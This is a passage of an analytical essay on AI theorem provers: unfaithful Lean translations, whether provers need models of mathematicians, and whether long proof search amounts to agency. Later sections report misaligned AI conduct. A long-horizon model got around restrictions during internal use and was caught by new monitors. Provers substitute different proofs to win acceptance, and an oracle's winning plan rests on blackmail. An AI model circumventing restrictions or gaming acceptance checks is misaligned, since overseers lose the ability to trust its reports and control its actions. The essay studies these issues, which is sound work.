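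The team doesn't claim that the paper is wrong, and it accepts that the Lean code proves the theorem. It attributes the mismatches to how an AI can turn a written proof into Lean. The AI can use the written proof as a guide, revise its code whenever Lean rejects it, and stop when Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the code follows the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the process even favours finding a different one.

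In a small experiment, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When the researchers asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

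A mismatch is less surprising because, by OpenAI's account, Astra translated an argument that a different model had produced. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, OpenAI says that agents running its internal model reached the result first, and that Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which the researchers noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has checked only one of them, which is the researchers' main point. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the theorem looks secure, but mathematicians still need to review the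 paper in the usual way.

Some authors are open about such differences. The proof supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), which deals with a related set of equations, notes that its Lean proof departs from the written one at some steps. Alpöge mostly avoided this issue in his work on the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times reports that he released Lean code and a four-page note instead of a traditional paper, so there was no full written proof for the code to differ from. But mathematicians had to extract the argument from the code.

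Astra didn't need to represent any weakness in Lean to produce these mismatches, because Lean is supposed to accept valid proofs. A translator has to track an argument's content to preserve the argument, but a reward for acceptance alone gives it no incentive to do so.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

When an AI translates the statement as well as the proof, a mistake can make the whole result worthless. Bastounis and colleagues give an example based on this equation:

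x + y = n

Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers x and y. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The claim is about a number that doesn't exist, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

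The researchers also prove that, for more complicated equations, no program can decide in every case whether the number exists, even with a device that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. However, this limit concerns handling every possible case, so it gives little indication of how hard ordinary textbooks are to translate. A cautious translator could always avoid this particular mistake by demanding a proof that the number exists before using it, though it would sometimes refuse a good definition.

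The practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. For one of the books, it claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who went through them and concluded that none was accurate. Meta had mostly used other AIs to check whether the translations were faithful. Judging a system by how many statements it gets through Lean favors misreadings that make the statements easier to prove. The formula for invalid proofs applies here too, with q as the chance of an accepted misreading.

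Even experts can disagree about whether a formal statement is the right one. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the official description of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. If the objection is right, even flawless code could fail to solve that part of the problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the company's earlier Navier–Stokes proof seems eligible for that problem's $1 million prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

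A prover can prove a formal statement without information about what its author meant. The author then has to find out whether it was the right statement. Provers may make that easier. A commenter on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argued that when proofs are easier to get, people can revise a specification more often, which narrows the gap between what they wrote and what they wanted. For example, researchers corrected the formal statement of one of the Erdős problems after they saw the agent's first proof.

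## Must a prover model human mathematicians?

A prover that works on a given formal statement doesn't need to model the proof's readers. Lean accepts a proof if every step is valid, whether it is an elegant page or a million badly organized lines. But an explanation of a proof has to suit its reader. It is disputed whether choosing what to prove also depends on people.

Some researchers tried to build provers on a theory of how mathematicians think. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, has a group at Cambridge that studies how people prove interesting theorems in order to get computers to do the same. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that it is now clear that language models can prove such theorems without his group's insights, so one of the main reasons for the work has disappeared. The models learned from a great deal of human mathematics and may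 have picked up human habits that nobody described to them, but their developers didn't need a theory of those habits.

### Proof as an argument with a sceptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes thinks that proofs presuppose an audience. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), she describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and a sceptic, who grants the premises and then tries to block the argument. The sceptic may ask why a step follows or offer a counterexample. The two also cooperate, since both want a good proof to succeed.

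She argues that this explains three features of proofs that would be puzzling if people had developed them for solitary thinking. Probable conclusions are good enough for most purposes, but every step of a proof has to follow with certainty because a sceptic could exploit any exception. The steps are small so that the sceptic can follow them. And a proof can start from premises that nobody believes, because in a debate the other side only has to grant them. She also points out that deductive proof took shape in ancient Greece, where people debated in public, and that people often solve logical puzzles better in groups than alone.

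Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The sceptic grants that a and b are odd. The prover writes them as a = 2m + 1 and b = 2n + 1, so that

a + b = 2(m + n + 1)

which is even. No counterexample will work against this argument. A child might still ask where 2m + 1 came from, though, while a mathematician would have accepted the claim without any steps.

So the sceptic catches mistakes and asks questions until the argument makes sense. Lean can't take over the questioning, because it accepts valid steps that no person finds illuminating. But it can take over catching mistakes completely, so a machine can produce formal proofs without a model of a human sceptic, even if Dutilh Novaes is right about why people invented proofs. A prover that writes in prose needs to know more about what counts as a gap, but another program can look for the gaps, as in Claude's August run.

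### What a reader needs

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he rejected the number of theorems proved as a measure of progress. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his comparison of counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

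Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of striking results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, though plenty of interesting questions remained, and some told him he was killing it. He thought people left partly because his papers were hard to follow without his background, and partly because they had wanted understanding more than answers. Something similar may be happening with AI. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field.

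Thurston also listed many ways to think about a derivative, such as the slope of a graph, the speed of a moving object, and the result of applying rules to symbols. A student may know the rules well enough to turn x³ into 3x² and still not see why the derivative of a ball's height is zero at the top of its flight. To help, a teacher has to work out that the student knows the rules but isn't thinking about speed.

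A teacher explaining derivatives needs a limited model of the student, covering what the student knows about derivatives and perhaps how much detail they can take in at once. It needn't include what the student fears or how to persuade them to do something. A textbook author can manage with even less by writing for a typical reader. But an explainer with no information about readers couldn't tell a helpful page from a useless one.

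### A program that looked for interesting mathematics

In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, described AM, a program that chose its own mathematical topics. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging how interesting they were. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one, and worked on the task with the highest score.

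One of AM's rules was to look at extreme cases. After AM had arrived at multiplication and divisors, it looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). AM then conjectured that every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Both conjectures are famous. AM didn't prove anything, but it reached them without any facts about the mathematicians who had made them famous.

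Later criticism made AM's discoveries less impressive. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's descriptions of AM with what he had documented about the program. They found discrepancies and argued that some important discoveries depended on rules that looked written to produce them. Lenat could also steer AM while it ran. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why they thought AM had worked. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, which is so close to elementary mathematics that a small change to such a program often produces another meaningful concept. Once AM had moved beyond these simple concepts, its changes mostly produced junk, and it stopped finding good new concepts.

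AM had no explicit model of mathematicians, but it contained a lot of their taste, because Lenat wrote its rules and people designed Lisp with mathematical functions in mind. AM shows that a program can find some interesting concepts by following rules, but not that anyone could write those rules without already knowing what mathematicians like.

### Measuring interest without people

More recent proposals try to define interest using only the structure of mathematics. One idea, which Barkeshli and colleagues discuss, is that a theorem is worth remembering if it is short to state but long to prove, because quoting it saves so much work. They define the efficiency of a statement P as

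E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

where l(P) is the length of the statement and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its shortest proof.

Suppose the only way to prove that a number is prime is to state, for each prime up to its square root, that this prime doesn't divide it. If each digit, sign or phrase counts as one symbol, "97 is prime" has 3 symbols. Its proof has four lines such as "2 doesn't divide 97", with 4 symbols each, followed by the statement itself, for a total of 19 symbols. The efficiency is therefore 19/3, or about 6.3. Suppose also that a proof can state a multiplication such as 7 × 13 = 91 without further steps.

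| Statement | Length | Length of shortest proof | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 is prime | 3 | 19 | 6.3 |
| 97 is prime and 7 × 13 = 91 | 11 | 37 | 3.4 |
| 997 is prime | 4 | 66 | 16.5 |

The measure gives a sensible result for the second statement. Joining an unrelated fact to a theorem with "and" makes the statement less efficient, so a machine using this measure would avoid much of the rubbish that comes from combining true statements at random. The measure does worse on the third statement, because it scores "997 is prime" more than twice as high as "97 is prime", and few mathematicians would call it more than twice as interesting. Larger primes tend to score even higher, so the machine would favour statements about them.

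Barkeshli and colleagues offer efficiency only as a starting point, and also suggest looking at how a theorem connects to others. A theorem may be a hub that many other proofs depend on, or a bottleneck that links two fields, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. "997 is prime" would score poorly on both measures.

A related measure of a definition is how much it shortens the library. Suppose a library spells out the same 10-symbol phrase 20 times. Replacing the phrase with a one-symbol name removes 180 symbols, so if the definition takes 12 symbols, the library ends up 168 symbols shorter. If the phrase appears only once, the definition makes the library 3 symbols longer. A machine can calculate this without any information about people, and it's a reasonable first test of which definitions are worth making.

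But the answer depends on the library. A definition that shortens a library about prime numbers may be useless in one about knots. If people wrote the library, their interests influence the measure, even though the formula has no term for them.

A system called Minimo avoids this by building its own library. It starts from axioms for arithmetic, and its language model trains only on Minimo's own results. It selects for conjectures that it can only just prove, because these give it the most useful practice. This is about as close as anyone has come to choosing what to prove without information about mathematicians. But Barkeshli and colleagues report that Minimo and a similar system have so far found theorems only in arithmetic and other elementary topics.

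### Interesting to whom?

The opposing view is that a theorem is interesting only relative to what some community already knows and wants. Barkeshli and colleagues take this seriously too. A theorem is surprising only to someone who expected something else. A proof becomes important if it follows many failed attempts over decades or centuries. Much of mathematics exists because people wanted to understand a world with three dimensions of space and one of time.

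They say that if no structural measure can pick out the mathematics that people value, AIs "must first understand us" to discover it. To understand us fully, an AI would have to grow up in our physical world. This is the best argument that superhuman mathematics requires a world model in the ordinary sense, but it applies to choosing theorems and concepts rather than to proving theorems.

The forced Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's model solved in September, shows why somebody might think a prover must model human mathematicians. Klainerman, who works on equations of this kind, thinks the solution teaches us little about real fluids because the flow it constructs is so unphysical. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth outside some exceptional set of starting conditions. The two questions are about the same equations, and a proof checker treats both alike. Klainerman prefers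 the second because he wants to understand fluids, and a machine without a model of that goal would have less reason to prefer it.

But a machine can use people's preferences without understanding where they come from. OpenAI's staff gave its agents a list of about 4,000 problems, and the agents didn't need to know why anyone had posed them. A developer could also train a program to predict which papers mathematicians will cite. That program would contain some information about mathematicians, but nothing about hunger or the weather. Collas objects that a program trained on past judgements learns only a proxy for them, and that mathematicians value a new concept for what they might later build on it, which citations collected today can't show.

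It is also unclear which mathematicians a machine should model. Gowers describes a spectrum from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value concepts as a means to that end, to those who mainly want to understand mathematics, and value problems because working on them helps. A machine that learned its taste from one group might produce work that the other finds uninteresting.

A machine might also choose theorems for its own purposes, such as a lemma that will make forty later proofs shorter. Whether people find the lemma interesting matters only if the aim is mathematics that people will value. The word "interesting" has to do with people when Gowers says that language models prove interesting theorems, but not when Minimo ranks a conjecture as interesting.

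### Has AI invented any concepts?

Klainerman accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct, but he claims they don't show that AI can invent new concepts and theories, which he regards as the creative core of mathematics.

Klainerman illustrates the difference with two nineteenth-century mathematicians. The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two using ordinary arithmetic and square roots. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula, even with higher roots, can solve every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois later explained why by associating each equation with a group. The group records the ways of exchanging the equation's solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them, and Galois showed that its structure determines whether such a formula can solve the equation. Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof,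 while groups have become fundamental throughout mathematics and science.

AI systems have done a lot of what Abel did, but it's harder to find an example of one doing what Galois did. Collas wrote in August that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, though he knew of nothing that would prevent it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible.

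Klainerman argues that language models may struggle to invent concepts because they learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that leads to new ones. A mathematician may see a shape or sense a pattern long before finding words for it. Klainerman also asks what a machine could optimize to discover algebra or calculus. Measuring how much a definition shortens a library is a partial answer, since it rewards concepts that people have never thought of. But Barkeshli and colleagues agree that nobody has yet found a good general way to reward a machine for inventing concepts.

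His point about finished texts is less convincing for systems that also learn from their own attempts. AlphaProof practised on millions of statements that had no published proof, which gave it experience of searching for proofs that it couldn't have got from textbooks. However, it was rewarded for finding proofs, not for inventing concepts.

The record supports Klainerman's claim as he words it, because solving a listed problem isn't the same as inventing a theory. The record is much weaker evidence that AI can't invent one. Companies mostly gave their systems existing problems, so the systems had little chance to do anything else. Mathematicians also need time to recognize the value of a new concept. Galois died in 1832, his main work appeared in print only in 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to absorb it. If one of the AI proofs from October contains an idea as good as his, we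 probably don't know it yet.

### Proofs that people can't read

The events of autumn 2026 clearly show the difference between proving a theorem and explaining it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a readable paper, in more than 175,000 Lean files by Business Today's count. Alpöge intends to simplify the argument and write it up properly. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) also mentions a draft explanation by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo.

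Many of the other results came with papers, but these weren't always much help. AI labs have flooded the field with papers that Hindustan Times calls "almost impenetrable to human minds". Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the labs were doing only one part of the job.

By then, 25 Fields Medal winners had protested in a letter of 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* describes the letter, which says that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding and that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes its complaint that companies often rush to announce solutions, without time for a proper write-up. More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a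 week.

Gowers agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it, because he thought readers could take it as a criticism of problem-solvers' attitude. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed more strongly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that the standard of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages written over decades, and no individual can fully absorb it. He thinks a group of mathematicians may need to interpret what an AI produces, as they already do with such human work.

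Some of that interpretation has been quick. For example, mathematicians competed to simplify OpenAI's claimed proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These hypothetical zeros of certain relatives of the Riemann zeta function would badly disrupt the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine describes an especially elegant version that Ben Green of Oxford got by talking to GPT-6 Astra. Green claims no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto was trying to use more elementary methods, which shortened his version to three pages.

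Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally asks an AI for the main ideas of AI papers instead of reading them directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and asks the AI questions when he gets stuck. To answer well, the AI has to address what he in particular hasn't understood. That exchange is much closer to Thurston's idea of mathematics than a folder of Lean files is.

So the models that help to produce unreadable proofs can also help to explain them. The autumn's events show that a company can get a correct proof, and have a checker accept it, without getting a readable one. The system behind the proof may still have been able to explain it, since the company may not have asked it to or may have been in a hurry to publish.

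They also don't show that the system had no model of mathematicians. Language models learn from papers, lectures and online discussions in which mathematicians explain things, complain about bad notation and argue about what matters. A model that predicts such text well will learn a good deal about the people who write it, but it doesn't follow that the model needs this knowledge to prove theorems.

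Collas reports that AI companies got disappointing results from training on published papers and online forums, and had to commission new texts from mathematicians. If that's right, it suggests that explanations written for human readers are valuable training data. But a good explanation contains more of the mathematics as well as more about the reader. It fills in steps that a research paper skips and says why a definition is useful, and a prover could benefit from this without learning anything about the intended reader. To test whether the information about the reader matters, a developer could turn the same explanations into plain lists of steps and reasons, remove every remark addressed to the reader, and see whether a model trained on the lists proves fewer theorems than one trained on the originals.

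## Is a long proof search a form of agency?

If agency means only choosing actions for their effects on an environment, a prover that splits a goal in two because the halves will be easier to prove has some agency. More precise definitions differ on such cases, so it helps to apply them to particular provers.

Three examples of a long proof search are a lister, a tree search and a team. The lister tries every possible proof in order of length. The tree search is a trained system like AlphaProof. The team is a group of subagents that work for days, like the 60 or so copies of Claude that studied the zeta zeros in August. All three could in principle produce the same proof, and a checker would accept it from any of them.

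### Four tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is whether treating a system as an agent helps us predict it. Taking this "intentional stance" means assuming that the system has goals and beliefs and expecting it to act sensibly given them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, thinks this stance is wrong for a calculator but increasingly useful for an AI agent. For example, when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person running it asks what it was trying to do.

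But a description in terms of goals can fit something that has none. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, "it is trying to stop the water" describes its behaviour perfectly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against a formal relative of Dennett's test. It instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. The rock would sit in the same place if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

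Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability p, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. So

chance of cheese after choosing right = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, this chance is 0.70, and the mouse should choose right. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q is 0.1, the chance falls to 0.30 and the mouse should choose left. It should also choose left if q stays at 0.9 but slipperier ice lowers p to 0.25. A mouse that switches after enough rounds to learn about the change is an agent, but a mouse that always chooses right isn't, even when right is the best choice.

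A thermostat fails this test. As Levine points out, if it is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. They likewise say that a trained policy that has stopped learning generally isn't an agent, but that the training process that produced it is.

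Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two kinds of process in a way that cuts across these tests. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is, and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process has to act in a situation that its own actions change, and it can take only one path. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that builds on his, gives a matching example of selection, a device that can teleport you anywhere and back until you have found the target.

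Many systems do both. A chess program is a controller, because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by trying out thousands of others that it never plays. Demski thinks controllers start to look like agents somewhere between the thermostat and the chess program, but he doesn't define agency as control, and he admits that he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

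In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) says an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The test depends only on behaviour, so passing it doesn't imply that the blender feels anything.

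### Trying the tests on three provers

Thinking of the lister as something that wants a proof makes our predictions worse. We would expect it to try promising ideas first, but it tries short strings first, however unpromising they are. It is also about as pure a case of selection as there is. In principle it does surprisingly well on the behavioural test, since no dead end can stop it from eventually proving any provable statement, but in practice it proves almost nothing.

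Whether the lister passes the mouse test depends on which variables we use to describe it. Suppose someone changes the checker's rules and the lister uses the new checker. It will now output a different string, which the new checker accepts. If our only variables are the string it outputs and whether the checker accepts it, the lister adapts its output to a change in what the output achieves, so it passes. If we add a variable for every string it tries and every verdict it gets, its rule is the same as before, so it fails. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables we include, so their definition alone doesn't settle whether proof search is agency.

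The tree search does better on Dennett's test. We can predict a good deal of its behavior by assuming that it prefers steps that shorten the rest of the proof, just as we predict a chess program by assuming that it wants to win. But it is closer to pure selection than the chess program is, because it can return to any earlier position and only the finished proof counts. Demski points out that an efficient search also has to choose well what to look at next. Those choices are a small control problem of their own, because the search can't recover the processing time it spends on a step, even if it later abandons that step.

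Suppose developers swap the effects of two Lean commands without updating the tree search. Its network will keep suggesting the wrong command, but the search will score the resulting positions poorly and try others, so the system as a whole will partly recover. If the system also trains on variants of the problem, as AlphaProof does, the network will adapt too.

The team adapts without any training. If its Python programs stop running, it can work out why or do without them. It also meets obstacles that aren't mathematical, such as a missing paper or a crashed computer. The August run is hard to explain without attributing goals and beliefs to the team. For example, Claude sent an argument to three reviewers because it suspected a mistake and wanted to find out whether there was one.

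| Test | Lister | Tree search | Team of subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a goal help us predict it? | No, its fixed order is a better guide | Yes, within a proof | Yes, and it's hard to do without one |
| Selection or control? | Selection | Selection among proofs, control over its time | Both, and some of its actions are permanent |
| Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Only on a coarse description | The network alone wouldn't, but the search would to some extent | Yes, once it notices |
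| Does it reach the same outcome despite obstacles? | In principle, but rarely in practice | Yes, if the obstacles are in the proof | Yes, including some outside mathematics |

The tests set different thresholds for agency but rank the provers in the same order. Provers rank higher when they can take more kinds of action and get past more kinds of obstacle. The ranking has little to do with how hard the theorems are.

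The number of agents in the team is less clear. Kenton and colleagues' method groups decisions by the objective they serve, so it would count 60 subagents with one objective as a single agent. They regard this kind of grouping as an error in their own example, where a person and a robot share a goal, but it seems much less of an error for copies of one model working on one theorem.

### Ends that lie in proofs

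Yudkowsky's point that people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones also suggests a simple argument that proof search is a form of agency. A prover uses lemmas only as steps toward the finished proof, and when a plan fails, it makes another plan to reach the same end. Someone building a bridge does the same, and it would be odd to say that only the bridge-builder is pursuing a goal.

The reply is that all of this is true, but the prover's goal is a finished proof, which is a state of the proof environment. The prover can reach it without having any goals about the physical world, and it can choose an induction for its effect on a formula without choosing anything for its effect on a person. Calling the tree search an agent in the proof environment therefore gives us no reason to expect it to act anywhere else.

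Soares thinks that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same thing, which seems to threaten this reply. His reason is that a large, surprising world keeps interfering with plans, so only a system that keeps returning to its target will reach it. Searching for a proof isn't much like that, because Lean displays the whole position, its rules stay the same, and nobody is trying to stop the prover. A long proof is more like a design task, where most of the work is thinking. One commenter on Soares's post doubted that his argument covers design tasks, though they accepted it for plans that have to survive surprises.

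A prover that can't compute everything can still run into surprises in mathematics. A lemma that looked easy can turn out to be false, and the prover then has to find another way to prove the theorem. So a long proof requires the persistence Soares describes, but only against mathematical obstacles.

The reply also relies on the prover having no actions except proof steps, which is true of the lister and the tree search but not of the team. The team's goal may be a proof, but it works toward it partly by downloading files, running programs and starting more copies, all of which affect real computers. A system can affect the world a great deal while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with it, as in the story of the machine that turns the solar system into computers.

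### Is the danger in the agent or in the search?

Yudkowsky thought people should "understand the work before understanding the engines", meaning that they should ask how much steering a task requires before asking what sort of machine does it. A commenter on his discussion with Ngo had distinguished "outcome pumps", which are effective at bringing about some outcome, from "consequentialists", which do so by considering and evaluating options. Yudkowsky asked the commenter to forget about consequentialists and think only about powerful outcome pumps.

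He has also suggested a way to measure the work, which Demski describes as asking how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. We can express this in bits:

work = log₂ (number of possibilities / number that hit the target)

The proof in the earlier example has 50 steps, and only one of the 20 options at each step is right. Finding it takes log₂(20^50), or about 216, bits of work whether the lister, the tree search or the team finds it, so the differences in the table don't affect this measure.

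This is a useful correction for anyone who thinks a system is weak because it doesn't look like an agent. But the measure leaves out what the system acts on. The 216 bits measure the selection of one string of proof steps, which doesn't move any physical object. Demski also points out that the measure is fairly objective for selection, where the possibilities are laid out explicitly. A controller takes only one path, so someone has to decide what else could have happened, and people may disagree about that.

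John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the danger lies in the search itself. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with him, considers a case where someone asks an oracle AI for a plan to cure cancer. If all possible plans were ranked by how likely they are to work, Wentworth thinks most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them also conflict with human values, which are complicated and take a lot of information to specify. This argument doesn't assume that any agent will choose a plan or act on one, so he thinks it's a mistake to look for the problem only in the AI that makes the decisions.

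A person could read the oracle's plans and throw out the bad ones, but might fail to recognise them or have to read a great many. If one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to check, finding a good one takes more than 100,000 years on average. A commenter replied that reviewers can judge which of two plans is better and training can favour the better ones, so reviewers don't have to wait for a perfect plan.

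For mathematics, it matters whether the list contains proofs or plans for getting a proof. A possible proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a string of symbols, and none of its steps is a way to acquire power. If it is flawed, that is usually because it's invalid, which a checker can detect. A plan for getting the hypothesis proved might include hiring number theorists, renting data centres, or stealing a rival's notes. The lister and the tree search look only through proofs, but the team can also look through plans, so Wentworth's argument applies much more directly to the team.

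An oracle that searches through plans for winning at chess could return one that doesn't depend on playing well. One commenter imagined asking for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle's plan is to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. He realises that his affair has been discovered, and he loses on purpose.

Ngo responded to the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including winning at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He thought Wentworth's argument clearly fails for chess, since people have built superhuman chess programs safely, and he guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure in every case, its structure alone can't show which tasks are dangerous, and Ngo didn't think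 anyone had explained why curing cancer would be one of them.

He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would have "a strong comparative disadvantage" at taking over the world. Humans are the opposite, because evolution prepared us much more for building civilisations than for mathematics. We have taken over the world but still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis. One commenter objected that this may only reflect how few people have tried to prove it. A fairer comparison would be with a history in which proving it was humanity's main aim.

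A comparative disadvantage also doesn't guarantee safety. A system that is a thousand times better than people at proofs and twice as good at persuasion has a comparative disadvantage at persuasion, but it can still out-persuade us. Ngo accepted that sufficiently general systems could easily take over even if that wasn't what they were best at. His claim was about the first systems that can do a given task. Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is mixed evidence for that claim. It is much more general than the prover Ngo imagined in 2021, but an expert guided it, and it may be general more because customers want that than because the proof required it.

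### What length adds

A search doesn't become more like an agent just by running longer. The solver for the Pythagorean triples problem ran for two days on a supercomputer, and it was doing the same sort of thing at the end as at the beginning. Levine uses a popular measure, an AI's "time horizon", as a rough way to track agency. Levine explains it as the difficulty of the tasks the AI completes about half the time, with difficulty measured by how long they take a skilled person. On a set of software tasks, it had risen from seconds to about 16 hours by May 2026. But the measure doesn't include a definition of a goal or a belief, and a program could do 16 hours' worth of human arithmetic in a moment without being much of an agent.

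Length matters more when later work depends on earlier work. A prover that works for a week needs a record of the theorem, the lemmas it has proved and the approaches that failed. Lean files can hold most of this, but they don't normally hold instructions unrelated to the proof, such as "don't contact anyone outside the company". A long-running prover could therefore retain its aim but lose the limits on how it may pursue it.

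A long proof search also needs persistence. Suppose each new idea independently has a one in a thousand chance of working. A prover that gives up after ten ideas succeeds about 1% of the time, while one that tries 10,000 almost certainly succeeds. The same arithmetic applies to any other obstacle the prover keeps trying to get past, including one that somebody put there on purpose.

When an approach fails, a tree search goes back to an earlier position and loses only time. The team can't always go back. If one subagent deletes a file that the others need, the team has to continue from there, which is closer to steering a missile than to searching a tree. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and reports short tests for each. Scores on one simple test of adaptability correlated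 at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The result is preliminary, and better models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation could be high even if adaptability didn't cause the higher SWE-bench scores.

With delegation, a whole system can have agency that the model inside it lacks. A language model asked how to reach a goal, given everything that has gone wrong so far, can give an excellent answer and then stop, which does not meet the behavioural test for wanting something. If a program carries out each answer, reports the result and asks the model again, the combined system keeps pursuing the goal despite obstacles. It therefore passes the test, even though the model is unchanged. If a person instead decides after each answer whether to continue, the developers keep most of the mathematical ability with much less agency.

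### A model built for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is a rare account of what happens when a strong mathematical model works by itself for a long time. OpenAI confirms that this model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and says it designed the model to work autonomously for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got around restrictions while pursuing a task, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

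OpenAI doesn't say that any of this happened while the model was working on the conjecture, so the account shows that a general model is persistent across tasks but is only indirect evidence about proof search. Still, the company attributes both the model's successes and its failures to this persistence. Earlier models would usually stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

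OpenAI paused access and made several changes, including building new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it compliant for longer. This fits the worry that a prover could keep pursuing its goal after losing track of its limits.

The company also added a monitor that examines the whole run, because a series of actions can be unacceptable even if each one looks fine. For example, an employee may be allowed to copy customer records to a laptop and to lend the laptop to visitors, but shouldn't lend it with the records on it. Lean can check a formal proof one step at a time, because the proof is valid if every step is. That kind of checking isn't enough for a prover that can also act on a computer.

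When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and by July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself, and the model may not have attempted the same things in the replays.

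### Do short training runs produce long-range goals?

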